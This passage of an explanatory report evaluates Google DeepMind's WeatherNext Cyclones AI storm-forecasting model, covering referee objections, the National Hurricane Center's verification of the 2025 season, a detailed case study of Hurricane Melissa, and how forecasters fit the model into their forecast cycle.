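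ENS and GenCast are ensembles too, so the objection doesn't apply to the comparisons with them. For track, the model's lead also doesn't depend on using averages. An average position can be misleading when an ensemble splits into groups, as ENS did for Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, because the average may fall between the groups, where few members put the storm. The test by Chalumeau and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring how densely the members clustered around the storm's real position, and the weather-only version of the model beat ENS for most storms.

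### Missed storms and new storms

Scoring only the cases that all the models share can conceal misses. If a model missed every difficult storm, those cases would be excluded for all the models, and its average error would look excellent. A referee warned that the rule was "highly favoring 'cautious' systems" and asked for each model's hit rate.

The developers declined to include a hit rate. They explained that NOAA does not always run HAFS for every storm, so a hit rate would count some storms HAFS was never run for as misses. They pointed instead to a second set of tests, which measured the forecasts' economic value to people deciding whether to take precautions. Those tests included every storm on record, so a model that missed many of them would show less value.

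Chalumeau and colleagues measured something close to the missing hit rate. For 53 storms from 2025 that reached hurricane strength, they counted the ensemble members that contained each storm. On average, 79% of members did so for the weather-only version of the model and 66% for ENS. This is good evidence that the new model's scores are not the result of excessive caution. However, the figures varied widely from storm to storm, and the researchers could not tell whether the lower figure for ENS was due to its forecasts or to how their tracker processed them.

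The forecasts began 12 hours before the first recorded wind of each storm, so the storm often had to form within the ensemble members' forecasts. The published tests do not score storm formation separately. A referee asked for at least one such test because the first manuscript stated that the model "handles tropical cyclogenesis", the formation of new cyclones. The developers instead removed the statement and argued that the economic-value tests cover formation indirectly, since a model has to predict new storms to do well in them.

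The developers' expectation that their model would beat ENS at predicting formation remains untested. Chalumeau and colleagues did not count false alarms, and a model could predict most of the real storms and also many that never formed. The economic-value tests do penalise false alarms, but their single score combines errors in predicting formation with errors in predicting tracks.

### The records behind the scores

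Every cyclone score in the study is based on estimates from two US agencies, which the developers also used in training. The first manuscript did not discuss this, and a referee asked the developers to explain the consequences for other parts of the world. They added a clarification that they had used these estimates for consistency, and mentioned that several agencies had raised the same question.

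Scoring forecasts against these estimates may favour the model slightly, because it learned from them and ENS and HAFS did not. Suppose analysts tend to overestimate the winds in a certain kind of storm by 5 knots when they have only satellite images. A network can learn that bias and score better for it, while a physics-based model that calculated the true wind would score worse. The effect should be smallest in the Atlantic, where aircraft often measure storms directly, and it should hardly affect tracks. All the comparisons with HAFS come from the NHC's area, which has the best records.

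One referee regretted that the published scores leave out the distance from a storm's centre to its strongest wind, because it helps forecasters anticipate storm surge and even HAFS struggles to predict it. The developers said they left it out because the records are unreliable, there were far fewer observations than for the other wind radii, and the version of HAFS they used elsewhere does not include it.

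The developers corrected the late version of HAFS themselves and showed the referees a comparison. WeatherNext Cyclones beat both HAFS and ENS at every lead time with available forecasts. *Nature* published the chart in the review file, but the developers wrote that they were not comfortable including it in the study.

The referee who asked about formation also noted that the manuscript claimed forecasts up to 15 days ahead but gave little evidence past day five. The developers replied that few cyclones last longer than a week, which leaves too few cases for direct comparisons of track and intensity at longer lead times. The tests of storm probabilities stop at day 10, where the ENS cyclone tracks end. Only the general weather forecasts have scores for the full 15 days.

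## The first season of live forecasts, 2025

On 12 June 2025, Google opened Weather Lab, a website where anyone can see the model's forecasts of active storms, and began sharing live forecasts with the NHC. The earlier tests had used storms from 2023 and 2024 that were already over, but the live forecasts were recorded before anyone knew what the storms would do. After the season, the NHC graded them by its usual procedure.

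### The launch of Weather Lab

*How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones* (Meares, 2025), an article on Google's blog, described the model as experimental. Google offered forecasters 50 possible outcomes for each storm, faster than any physics-based model could produce them. It also claimed state-of-the-art accuracy for track and intensity, based on "preliminary internal evaluations". The article's examples were all successes. In one, the model predicted seven days ahead that Cyclone Alfred would weaken and make landfall near Brisbane.

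The developers Ferran Alet and Tom Andersson had shown the model to NHC staff in Miami in March. One specialist there had once written a paper suggesting that track forecasts might have reached their limit. Andersson told Meares that this specialist called the model's performance "potentially revolutionary". A developer's recollection is weak evidence, but the specialist was presumably hard to impress.

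Invited testers used the forecasts for about two months before Meares wrote the article. One NHC forecaster told Google's Olivia Graham that the display was helpful, but that much of the job concerns storms that have not formed yet. The team then built an "expert mode", which shows small circles on the map where a cyclone might form. Each circle represents one of 50 ensemble members, or a chance of about 2%.

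The NHC was cautious with the new AI models and tested them first. Wallace Hogsett, its science operations officer and a co-author of the *Nature* study, said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the 2025 season was "all about experimentation". Forecasters began using the models as guidance during the season as they gained experience with them.

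The NHC's records of the model's forecasts begin partway through the season, so Cangialosi and colleagues had to leave the first two Atlantic storms and the first five eastern Pacific storms out of the model comparisons in their verification report for 2025. The fifth eastern Pacific storm was Hurricane Erick, which hit southern Mexico as a Category 3 on 19 June, a week after the launch. The NHC badly underestimated how fast Erick would strengthen, so the comparisons omit one of the year's hardest intensity forecasts.

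### Why a live season is a harder test

Developers who test a model on past storms can try several designs and keep the one that scores best. The WeatherNext developers reduced this risk by freezing their training procedure before retraining the model for each test year, but they still knew how those seasons had turned out. In a live season, nobody can adjust a forecast after seeing what the storm did.

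The starting data are also rougher. Alet and colleagues note that the live tracker has no best track to use, so it starts from TCVitals, a file of estimates that forecasters make in real time. The first position can be quite inaccurate for a weak storm with no clear eye.

*2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin) states that some of the AI systems were not consistently available when forecasters needed them. The final comparisons included only models that were available at least two-thirds of the time at every lead time. WeatherNext Cyclones met that standard in both of the NHC's basins.

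One of the study's referees had evaluated live forecasts from Weather Lab in separate research. In the *Peer Review File*, this referee called live forecasting "significantly harder than standard ML evaluation" and reported, without giving figures, that the model's probabilities for intensity and rapid intensification were still better than those of existing models.

A single live season is a small sample. The Atlantic had 13 named storms in 2025, and the NHC issued 240 forecasts for them, compared with about 325 in a typical year. The eastern Pacific had 18 named storms and 298 forecasts.

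Atlantic storms were about as predictable as usual in track but much less so in intensity. Three reached Category 5, the most since 2005, and the basin had 23 episodes of rapid intensification. The crude statistical baseline for intensity had errors about 65% above its five-year average in three-day forecasts and 90% above it in five-day forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, both track and intensity were somewhat easier to forecast than normal.

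### Track errors in 2025

Cangialosi and colleagues graded the model's ensemble mean, adjusted to each storm's latest position and wind as the other late-arriving models were. The table gives average track errors in nautical miles. The consensus column shows HCCA, an average of several models weighted by their past performance. The HAFS column shows HAFS-A, the main version.

| Basin and lead time | WeatherNext Cyclones | NHC official | Consensus | HAFS | ECMWF single forecast | US global model |
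|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 24 hours | 26 | 31 | 31 | 45 | 38 | 46 |
| Atlantic, 48 hours | 41 | 49 | 53 | 72 | 65 | 79 |
| Atlantic, 72 hours | 67 | 81 | 87 | 107 | 103 | 129 |
| Atlantic, 96 hours | 112 | 114 | 118 | 145 | 126 | 221 |
| Atlantic, 120 hours | 173 | 169 | 162 | 180 | 175 | 362 |
| Eastern Pacific, 24 hours | 28 | 27 | 26 | 33 | 35 | 30 |
| Eastern Pacific, 48 hours | 39 | 41 | 43 | 57 | 54 | 55 |
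| Eastern Pacific, 72 hours | 45 | 53 | 57 | 85 | 71 | 78 |
| Eastern Pacific, 96 hours | 57 | 78 | 82 | 120 | 100 | 119 |
| Eastern Pacific, 120 hours | 87 | 112 | 121 | 163 | 136 | 159 |

No other individual model had a lower average track error than WeatherNext Cyclones in the Atlantic or eastern Pacific at any lead time. It also had smaller errors than the NHC's forecasters, who beat most models in most years, at every lead time from 12 to 96 hours in the Atlantic and from 36 hours onward in the eastern Pacific. Cangialosi and colleagues wrote that it "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecasts up to 72 hours, but "slightly" understates the difference at 60 and 72 hours, when its errors were 18% smaller. The official eastern Pacific forecasts set accuracy records from 24 to 120 hours, but the model's four-day error was still 27% smaller.

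The official forecast and the consensus were both slightly better than DeepMind's model at five days in the Atlantic and during the first day in the eastern Pacific. These gaps are too small to mean much. The five-day Atlantic averages, for example, come from 59 forecasts of a few storms, and the official forecast led by less than 5 nautical miles.

These figures also provide a rough check on the "extra day". In the Atlantic, the model's three-day error was about the same as the two-day error of ECMWF's single forecast, the best of the physics-based models at that range. By five days the advantage had disappeared, with errors of 173 and 175 nautical miles. In the eastern Pacific the model gained more than a day, since its five-day forecasts were more accurate than ECMWF's four-day ones. (The comparison is only approximate, because fewer storms last long enough to count at the longer lead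 times.)

The live results were close to those from the developers' own tests. The model's average error over all 108 five-day forecasts in the two basins was about 250 km, compared with about 230 km in the tests, which used storms from 2023 and 2024. The storms were different, but a model that was only tuned to past seasons would probably have done much worse on a new one.

Cangialosi and colleagues did not evaluate ENS. ENS had beaten ECMWF's single forecast at five days in the earlier tests, so it might have matched WeatherNext Cyclones at that range in the Atlantic. But when Chalumeau and colleagues tested the weather-only version of WeatherNext Cyclones, it beat ENS for most of 2025's hurricane-strength storms.

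The US global model performed very poorly in the Atlantic, with a five-day error more than twice that of WeatherNext Cyclones. Hurricane Melissa contributed to this error. Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025* reports that the US model's five-day forecasts for that storm missed by more than 500 miles (800 km) on average. The contrast between the two models drew a lot of attention, but ECMWF's forecast and the consensus are harder to beat than the US model.

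Brian McNoldy, a Miami hurricane specialist who did not work on the *Nature* study, reached similar figures before the NHC finished its review. *Google's new hurricane model was breathtakingly good this season* gives five-day errors, based on preliminary data, of 165 nautical miles for WeatherNext Cyclones and 360 for the US global model. The NHC's final averages were 173 and 362.

Hogsett nevertheless encouraged people to follow the official forecast, calling it "the most skillful and consistent" and saying it surpassed any individual model. By his own center's figures, the official track forecasts were not the most skillful in 2025. He may be right about consistency. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts changed less from one cycle to the next than those of the US, ECMWF and British global models, which matters to emergency managers who plan around them. But that comparison did not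 include WeatherNext Cyclones.

Forecasters could consult the model before they issued the official forecast, so that forecast wasn't independent either. It probably owed some of its accuracy to the model.

WeatherNext Cyclones stood out from other AI models by forecasting both track and intensity well. ECMWF's AI model also had lower track errors than the official forecast over the Atlantic and Pacific combined, but its intensity forecasts were "a total flop" with no skill, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). DeMaria and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2023.

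### Intensity errors in 2025

The next table gives average intensity errors in knots for the same forecasts.

| Basin and lead time | WeatherNext Cyclones | NHC official | Consensus | HAFS | ECMWF single forecast | US global model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 24 hours | 9.4 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 | 14.8 | 12.8 |
| Atlantic, 48 hours | 12.3 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.5 | 24.3 | 20.2 |
| Atlantic, 72 hours | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 16.2 | 29.6 | 25.8 |
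| Atlantic, 96 hours | 17.3 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| Atlantic, 120 hours | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 21.8 | 35.3 | 32.2 |
| Eastern Pacific, 24 hours | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 11.4 |
| Eastern Pacific, 48 hours | 11.5 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 18.6 | 15.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 72 hours | 12.9 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 13.8 | 20.3 | 17.1 |
| Eastern Pacific, 96 hours | 15.9 | 14.5 | 14.6 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 19.3 |
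| Eastern Pacific, 120 hours | 16.7 | 14.2 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 26.0 | 18.5 |

In the Atlantic, WeatherNext Cyclones was the best individual model for forecasting intensity over the first four days. Its three-day forecasts had a lower average error than HAFS's two-day forecasts. It was slightly better than the official forecast from 36 to 60 hours and matched it at 72 hours. This was a strong result for a model with a 28 km grid in a season with many violent storms. At five days, HAFS and HMON were as good or better.

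The eastern Pacific results were weaker. The official forecasts and the consensus were both more accurate than WeatherNext Cyclones at every lead time. Among individual models, WeatherNext Cyclones led for the first two days, then fell behind HAFS-B and finally behind HAFS-A. At five days, HAFS-A's average error was 28% smaller than that of WeatherNext Cyclones. That difference comes from only 49 forecasts, but it's larger than most of the gaps commentators have cited in the AI model's favour.

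Early reports had been more favorable. In November 2025, Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) called the model the top performer for both track and intensity in both basins. The preliminary figures came from James Franklin, a retired chief forecaster at the NHC. Michigan Public (2025) also used his chart of Atlantic track errors. Franklin is an expert on grading hurricane forecasts but also a co-author of the *Nature* study, so these reports were less independent than they may have seemed. The NHC's final figures support the early findings on track, but not on eastern Pacific intensity beyond two days.

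The model's three-day intensity error averaged about 14 knots across the two basins, compared with around 11 in the developers' tests. The difficult Atlantic season could easily explain the difference.

The results for rapid intensification were less impressive. For Atlantic storms in 2025, Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin plotted the share of episodes that each model predicted against its false alarms. The official forecasts beat all the models, and WeatherNext Cyclones matched HWRF, the forerunner of HAFS, on both measures. The season had plenty of these episodes. According to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, Hurricane Erin's wind rose by 75 knots in 24 hours and Humberto's by 55.

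This doesn't necessarily conflict with the referee's favourable report, because the referee evaluated the ensemble's probabilities, while the NHC graded the ensemble mean. The mean rises by 30 knots in a day only if the storm strengthens quickly at about the same time in most members. If 15 of the 50 members predict rapid intensification, the mean may show a modest rise, even though the members give a 30% chance of rapid intensification.

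### The tracker upgrade of 25 September

WeatherNext Cyclones' neural network stayed the same throughout the season, though the tracker changed on 25 September. The model therefore could not learn from its mistakes and correct itself "on-the-fly", an ability that Local 10's November article also attributed to AI weather models.

The original tracker estimated a storm's properties by averaging over the cells around its centre, giving more weight to cells where the network predicted a higher probability of a storm. This blurred the results, because the values can change from one cell to the next. The new tracker interpolates the values at the centre instead. If a wind-radius channel has 130 nautical miles at the centre of Marlow, the invented storm, and 110 in the surrounding cells, the old tracker might have reported 117, while the new one would report close to 130.

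The upgrade also added the pruning step. Alet and colleagues reran the 2025 forecasts with each tracker to measure the effect of the upgrade, which gave them three sets of results:

| Results | Tracker | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Old until 25 September, new afterwards | The forecasts that forecasters received |
| Recomputed with the old tracker | Old all season | Accuracy without the upgrade |
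| Recomputed with the new tracker | New all season | Accuracy of the version in the *Nature* study |

The upgrade noticeably improved forecasts of intensity and greatly improved those of wind radii. Track forecasts were similar with either version, as the developers told the referees. A storm's maximum wind depends less on the exact position of its centre than its wind radii do, which would explain why intensity forecasts improved less.

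For most of the summer, a flaw in the tracker gave forecasters much worse wind radii than the network could provide. Evaluations of the model's storm-size forecasts from August therefore mainly reflect that flaw. The NHC's averages for track and intensity include forecasts made with both the old and new trackers. About 70% of the Atlantic season's activity came after 10 September, so the new tracker probably handled a large share of it.

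The recomputed results better indicate how the current version would perform, because that version uses the new tracker. They are a weaker test, since the developers changed the tracker after watching the old one run for three months. The risk that this inflated the results is small, because the developers replaced a general method of reading the maps and did not retrain the network on the season's storms. But only the live scores measure how much the model helped forecasters in 2025, and the NHC did not publish any for wind radii.

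The developers' evaluation of 2025 covers only the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. They told the referees that the official records for other oceans were still provisional, with storm classifications not yet final and the US agencies' wind estimates less reliable. For those oceans, where most of the world's tropical cyclones form, the developers' evidence for the complete model still comes from 2023 and 2024.

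## Hurricane Melissa, October 2025

Hurricane Melissa made landfall near New Hope, in south-western Jamaica, at 17:25 Universal Time on 28 October 2025. Its 160-knot (185 mph) winds tied the record for an Atlantic landfall, according to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026), which summarises the NHC's final report. Five days earlier, Melissa had been a lopsided tropical storm with 40-knot winds. Melissa is the main example in Gizmodo's award to the model, and Google DeepMind says the model helped the NHC predict the storm's sudden strengthening and its landfall.

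NHC forecasters publish a short discussion with each forecast, explaining which models they followed and which they set aside. The discussions of Melissa record what WeatherNext Cyclones predicted before the outcome was known. Forecasters usually cited the model's ensemble mean, labeled GDMI, and sometimes reported how many of the ensemble's 50 members supported a particular scenario.

### Where the storm would go

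Melissa formed in the central Caribbean, where areas of high pressure to its south-east and north-west pushed it in opposite directions, so it barely moved for days. Strong winds aloft also tilted it, so its upper part was not directly above its centre at the surface. Down To Earth's *Hurricane Melissa turned sharply to devastate Jamaica* explains that upper winds push a tall, strong storm much more than a weak, lopsided one.

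Melissa's path therefore depended on how soon it became organised. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 2* (2025), forecasters described two possibilities. If the storm pulled itself together early, it could turn north-east over Hispaniola, the island that Haiti shares with the Dominican Republic. If it stayed tilted, it would probably stall and then drift west. The models took days to agree. (Times here are Miami time, four hours behind Universal Time.)

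| Forecast | WeatherNext Cyclones | Physics-based models | Highest wind in official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Oct, 11 am (7 days before landfall) | Most members stay in the Caribbean | US global model and HWRF turn north-east; others stall or drift west | 70 knots |
| 22 Oct, 11 am (6 days) | Mean turns north-east; many members hit Hispaniola | US global model turns north-east; ECMWF moves slowly north-north-west | 105 knots |
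| 23 Oct, 11 am (5 days) | Mean crosses Jamaica | ECMWF passes south of Jamaica, HMON north | 115 knots |
| 23 Oct, 5 pm (just under 5 days) | Mean jumps south-west, close to ECMWF | HAFS shifts north and east | 125 knots |
| 23 Oct, 11 pm (4½ days) | Passes south of Jamaica, then turns north near its western end | ECMWF similar; US global model and HAFS pass east of Jamaica | 125 knots |
| 25 Oct, 11 am (3 days) | Drifts west or slightly south of west before turning | ECMWF and HAFS drift west-north-west towards Jamaica | 135 knots |
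| 25 Oct, 5 pm (just under 3 days) | Similar | US global model now hits Jamaica too | 140 knots |

The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025) reported that most members of the US, ECMWF and Google ensembles kept Melissa in the Caribbean, and the storm did stay there for the next week.

A day later, WeatherNext Cyclones' forecast got worse. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 5* (2025), its mean now turned north-east, as the US global model did. ECMWF's model did not, and it was right. The forecasters mostly followed ECMWF but put their track slightly further east "out of respect of the reliable GDMI aid". Six days before landfall, the AI model had therefore shifted the official forecast slightly in the wrong direction, but the official position for Monday morning was still within about 50 nautical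 miles of the storm's actual position.

Michigan Public reported that Google's model correctly forecast Melissa's path and Category 5 strength a week before landfall, when other models' forecasts differed. That overstates the model's accuracy, because six days before landfall many of its ensemble members showed the storm heading for Hispaniola.

On the morning of Thursday 23 October, WeatherNext Cyclones' mean track crossed Jamaica, between ECMWF's track to the south and HMON's to the north (*Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 9* (2025)). By the afternoon it had "abruptly shifted" to the south-west and lay close to ECMWF's, forecaster Philippe Papin wrote in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025). That night both models, along with the British and Canadian ones, forecast that the storm would pass south of Jamaica before turning north near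 or beyond the island's western end (*Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 11* (2025)). This was close to what happened. ECMWF's model had therefore forecast a slow drift west, rather than a track towards Hispaniola, before WeatherNext Cyclones did.

WeatherNext Cyclones did better at predicting Melissa's short-term direction. On Saturday 25 October, it and ECMWF's AI model forecast that Melissa would move west or slightly south of west for the next day or so, while ECMWF's physics-based model and HAFS forecast that it would edge north towards Jamaica (*Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025)). That night the storm was moving just south of due west, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 19* (2025). The direction also mattered for Melissa's strength, because the longer the centre stayed offshore, the more time it had over very warm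 water.

In the NHC's review of the season, Reinhart singled out the official forecast from Friday morning, four days before landfall, which missed the storm's position by only 11 nautical miles. Papin had based its track on a blend of the Google mean and the consensus model HCCA (*Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 13* (2025)). The forecast was very good, but also lucky. Saturday morning's forecast for the same time had an extra day of observations, yet it put the storm 67 nautical miles from the position forecast on Friday, so it must have missed by at least 56.

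Over the whole storm, the official five-day track forecasts for Melissa missed by an average of about 100 nautical miles, half the NHC's average for the previous five years. Reinhart found that WeatherNext Cyclones was as accurate as the official forecast or slightly better, and considerably more accurate than any other individual model.

### From 40 knots to Category 5

The early forecasts of Melissa's strength were far too low. On 21 October, the NHC expected "slow and steady" strengthening to 70 knots by Sunday morning. That morning, Melissa's winds were about 120 knots, having risen 50 knots in 24 hours (*Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 20* (2025)).

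Forecasters began to correct this on Wednesday 22 October, mainly because of the regional physics-based models. They raised the five-day forecast to 105 knots in the morning and 115 knots in the afternoon. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 6* (2025), Papin noted that HAFS and HMON predicted an even stronger storm. Neither the morning nor the afternoon discussion cites the Google model's intensity forecast.

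The Google ensemble became important on Thursday afternoon, when all 50 members showed Melissa becoming a major hurricane (Category 3 or higher). The storm's winds were still only 40 knots, and its centre was partly exposed. Papin forecast winds of 125 knots, a Category 4, within four days. Some regional models forecast even stronger winds.

That forecast timed Melissa's intensification very well. It predicted 80 knots on Saturday afternoon and 100 in the early hours of Sunday. The NHC's live estimates were 80 knots at 5 pm on Saturday, 100 at 11 pm and 120 at 5 am. Friday morning's forecast was much worse, with only 85 knots for Sunday morning, although by Friday morning every Google member showed Melissa reaching at least Category 4. Papin wrote that the main uncertainty was when the rapid intensification would start.

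On Saturday morning roughly 40 of the 50 Google members reached Category 5, about as many as in previous runs. Papin kept the official peak forecast at 135 knots, just below the 137-knot threshold for Category 5, and wrote "I am not ready to forecast that intensity yet", because the track was still uncertain. Six hours later he raised the peak to 140 knots (*Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025)). The share of Google members reaching Category 5 had not changed, but the storm had strengthened from 60 to 80 knots, and the latest HAFS-A run also reached Category 5.

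HAFS had been producing a Category 5 storm "on and off" for several days, but a forecaster with one run at a time can't easily tell a likely outcome from a fluke. Agreement among four-fifths of an ensemble, run after run, is much more persuasive. Local 10 reported that the model gave forecasters extra confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts. In their preview of the season's results, Cangialosi and colleagues said much the same about AI ensembles, but they gave equal credit to improvements in the regional hurricane models. Gizmodo wrote that the model "allowed" the NHC to predict the rapid intensification, which omits the regional models' contribution.

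Even the highest official forecasts of Melissa's intensity were too low. The storm peaked at 165 knots, and the forecast issued the day before landfall predicted 140 knots for Tuesday morning (*Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 25* (2025)). Over the whole storm, though, the NHC's intensity forecasts had smaller errors than every model's, including WeatherNext Cyclones', up to four days ahead. The NHC's forecast for Melissa was 35 knots too low almost five days ahead, whereas its forecast for Hurricane Otis in 2023 was 70 knots too low less than a day before landfall.

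On Saturday afternoon, the NHC forecast that Melissa would reach 140 knots at sea, then weaken to 130 knots, a Category 4, before landfall. Cangialosi and colleagues therefore overstate the forecast slightly when they say that the NHC gave almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall, though Papin stressed that there was "very little practical difference" between the two categories for people in Jamaica.

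Some of the remaining error may come from the starting data. In a review of its own Melissa forecasts, ECMWF asked whether the storm was too small for its analysis system to handle properly, even with plenty of aircraft measurements. WeatherNext Cyclones starts from ECMWF's analyses, so any resulting errors in them would have affected its forecasts too.

### What the 80% refers to

Lapointe put the confidence at about 80% five days ahead and nearly 100% three days ahead, and linked to a Google DeepMind post about the storm. The article doesn't specify whose confidence this was, or whether the figures apply to the strengthening, the landfall or both together.

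The percentage is more likely a share of the model's ensemble, in which 80% would be 40 of 50 members, than an NHC estimate. In the four NHC discussions closest to those times, two on Thursday and two on Saturday, the forecasters gave no percentage of their own for either event.

The NHC did report several counts of that kind, all about the storm's strength, including in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 14* (2025) and *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 16* (2025).

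| Forecast | Event | Google members |
|---|---|---|
| 23 Oct, 5 pm | Reaches Category 3 or higher | 50 of 50 |
| 24 Oct, 11 am | Reaches Category 4 or higher | All |
| 24 Oct, 5 pm | Reaches Category 5 | A majority |
| 25 Oct, 5 am | Category 4 or 5 by Monday afternoon | 41 of 50 |
| 25 Oct, 11 am | Reaches Category 5 | Roughly 40 of 50 |
| 25 Oct, 5 pm | Reaches Category 5 | Four-fifths |

These numbers fall from 100% five days ahead to about 80% three days ahead, while Gizmodo's rise. They fall because the forecasters had started counting a rarer event, not because a severe storm had become less likely in the model's forecasts. The same ensemble can give 100% or 80% depending on which event is counted, so a percentage means very little unless the event is defined.

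The order in Gizmodo's account fits forecasts of landfall better. By Saturday nearly all the reliable models had Melissa hitting Jamaica, and the share of Google's ensemble members that did could well have risen from 80% to almost 100% over the previous two days. But none of the four discussions gives that figure. On Thursday the model's mean track crossed the island in one run and shifted south-west in the next, and Papin wrote that the shifting tracks "highlight the uncertainty of the overall track forecast". Google DeepMind probably counted the ensemble members that made landfall in Jamaica. Gizmodo's readers would have understood the percentages as the NHC's confidence in the whole forecast, but the discussions do not support that reading.

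One storm is also not enough to establish that 80% was the right probability. If one model gives a landfall an 80% chance and another gives it 50%, a landfall would favour the first model by a ratio of only 80 to 50, or 1.6 to 1. It would take many storms to tell which model's probabilities were better.

People chose Melissa as an example after the forecast had succeeded, so it is not a random pick from the season. In their full verification report, Cangialosi and colleagues noted that the NHC's track errors were much larger for Imelda and Fernand, and that Jerry failed to strengthen as predicted. Those were the official forecasts, not the AI model's, but they show how much accuracy varies from storm to storm, even with the model available.

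### Whether Jamaica gained a day

The extra day in Google DeepMind's announcement is an average over storms from 2023 and 2024. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent figure for Melissa. In Reinhart's comparison, WeatherNext Cyclones forecast the storm's track much more accurately than other individual models, but Reinhart did not convert that lead into hours.

Such a figure would be unreliable in any case. Melissa was a tropical cyclone for about ten days, so its five-day forecasts overlapped heavily, and many of them depended on whether it would turn north-east early. A model that got this right would appear very accurate over the whole storm. Cangialosi and colleagues say that even the NHC's crude baselines are probably less useful for judging forecasts of a single storm.

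Jamaica came under a tropical storm watch on 21 October, a week before landfall. The NHC then expected Melissa to pass close by on Thursday, 23 October, as a tropical storm of about 60 knots. Jamaica got a week's notice instead of the usual 48 hours mostly because the storm stalled, and an extra day of forecast accuracy again had little to do with it.

By early Friday, Jamaica was under a hurricane watch and a tropical storm warning, according to an NHC advisory copied into a thread on the Storm2K weather forum, *NATL* (2025). By Saturday afternoon it was under a hurricane warning. On Tuesday and Wednesday, the NHC had told people to finish their preparations by Thursday, and on Friday night it gave them until late Saturday (*Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 15* (2025)). On Monday it told Jamaicans not to leave their shelters.

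Better forecasts changed what people were preparing for. On Tuesday 21 October, the official forecast was for a Category 1 hurricane at worst. By Thursday afternoon, it was for a Category 4 at Jamaica's western end, which gave people almost five days to prepare. WeatherNext Cyclones supported that upgrade, but so did the regional models, and forecasters had already been raising the wind forecast since Wednesday morning.

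Google DeepMind says the advance warning gave "teams on the ground critical time to prepare". Its announcement does not name the teams or identify any evacuation or delivery of supplies that happened sooner because of the model. Measuring the model's contribution would require estimating what the NHC would have forecast without it, and what Jamaica's authorities and aid agencies would then have done differently. I am not aware of any such estimate.

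### Deaths and damage

Melissa killed 45 people in Jamaica, 43 in Haiti, four in the Dominican Republic and one in Cuba, by Reinhart's preliminary count. The Watchers give a total of 95, which includes two people who died when an aircraft supporting the relief effort crashed in Florida. The damage in Jamaica was about $8.8 billion, or 41% of the country's annual economic output. The storm surge raised the sea by 2.1 to 3.3 metres, and 817 mm of rain fell at Knock Patrick. An outbreak of leptospirosis, a bacterial disease, followed in flooded areas.

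Comparing these figures with those from Hurricane Otis, which killed at least 52 people in Mexico after hardly any warning, doesn't reveal how many lives the better forecast saved, because the two storms hit places with different housing and terrain. Most of the damage would have happened regardless of the forecast, since a warning gives people time to evacuate but can't do much to protect buildings.

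Nearly half of the deaths were in Haiti, although the storm's centre never came ashore there. Camp Perrin, in the south-west, had 934 mm of rain, and rivers overflowed. The NHC had warned of flash floods in Haiti from its first discussion, on 21 October, and by the afternoon of 23 October it was forecasting catastrophic ones. WeatherNext Cyclones' storm forecasts do not include rain.

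## How forecasters and disaster planners use the forecasts

People in the path of a hurricane like Melissa mostly act on official forecasts rather than model output. WeatherNext Cyclones therefore helps them only to the extent that it changes the official forecast while they still have time to act.

### One forecast cycle in Miami

The NHC's forecast cycle for Marlow, the invented storm 750 nautical miles from an island, starts at 12:00 Universal Time on Monday, when the forecaster on duty estimates the storm's position and wind. It ends at 15:00, when the center releases the forecast. The newest run of the US global model arrives about an hour too late for that forecast, according to *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

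| Universal Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 06:00 | Starting time of the WeatherNext Cyclones run that the forecaster will use |
| 12:00 | The forecast cycle begins |
| 12:30 | Latest useful arrival time for the 06:00 model runs |
| 15:00 | The NHC releases its forecast |
| About 16:00 | The US global model finishes its noon run |
| 18:00 | The next cycle begins |

A model that makes a 15-day forecast in about a minute still has this problem, because it has to wait for its starting data. ECMWF's noon analysis includes observations made up to three hours after noon, so it can't be complete before the NHC's forecast is due. The forecaster therefore has to use the 06:00 run, shifted to match Marlow's latest position and wind.

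Speed does give WeatherNext Cyclones an advantage over ENS. Alet and colleagues say a run must arrive within six and a half hours of its starting time to be useful. ENS normally misses that deadline, so at noon the forecaster usually has only the midnight run. The NHC's software doesn't adjust runs more than 12 hours old.

Forecasters can view the ensemble next to other guidance. The National Weather Service published an image of Tropical Storm Gabrielle from the center's experimental display system, with Google's ensemble in orange and a NOAA AI model's ensemble in yellow. Weather Lab also plots the official models for comparison, as Meares described.

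Forecasters must judge how much weight to give each model, and their discussions of Melissa show them relying on the Google model too much at one point and too little at another. Six days before landfall, they moved their forecast track east partly because of the model, which turned out to be wrong. Three days later, Philippe Papin kept the forecast peak just below Category 5, although about 40 of the 50 ensemble members predicted a stronger storm, and his forecast proved too cautious.

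Forecasters also have to consider their previous forecast. Suppose the new run puts Marlow's Thursday position 60 nautical miles further north than the last one. If the forecaster moves the official track by the full 60 miles and the next run swings back, the island's officials will have changed their plans twice for nothing. The forecaster might instead move it by only 20 miles and wait. NHC director Michael Brennan, interviewed in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), described this continuity between forecasts as a large part of what people add.

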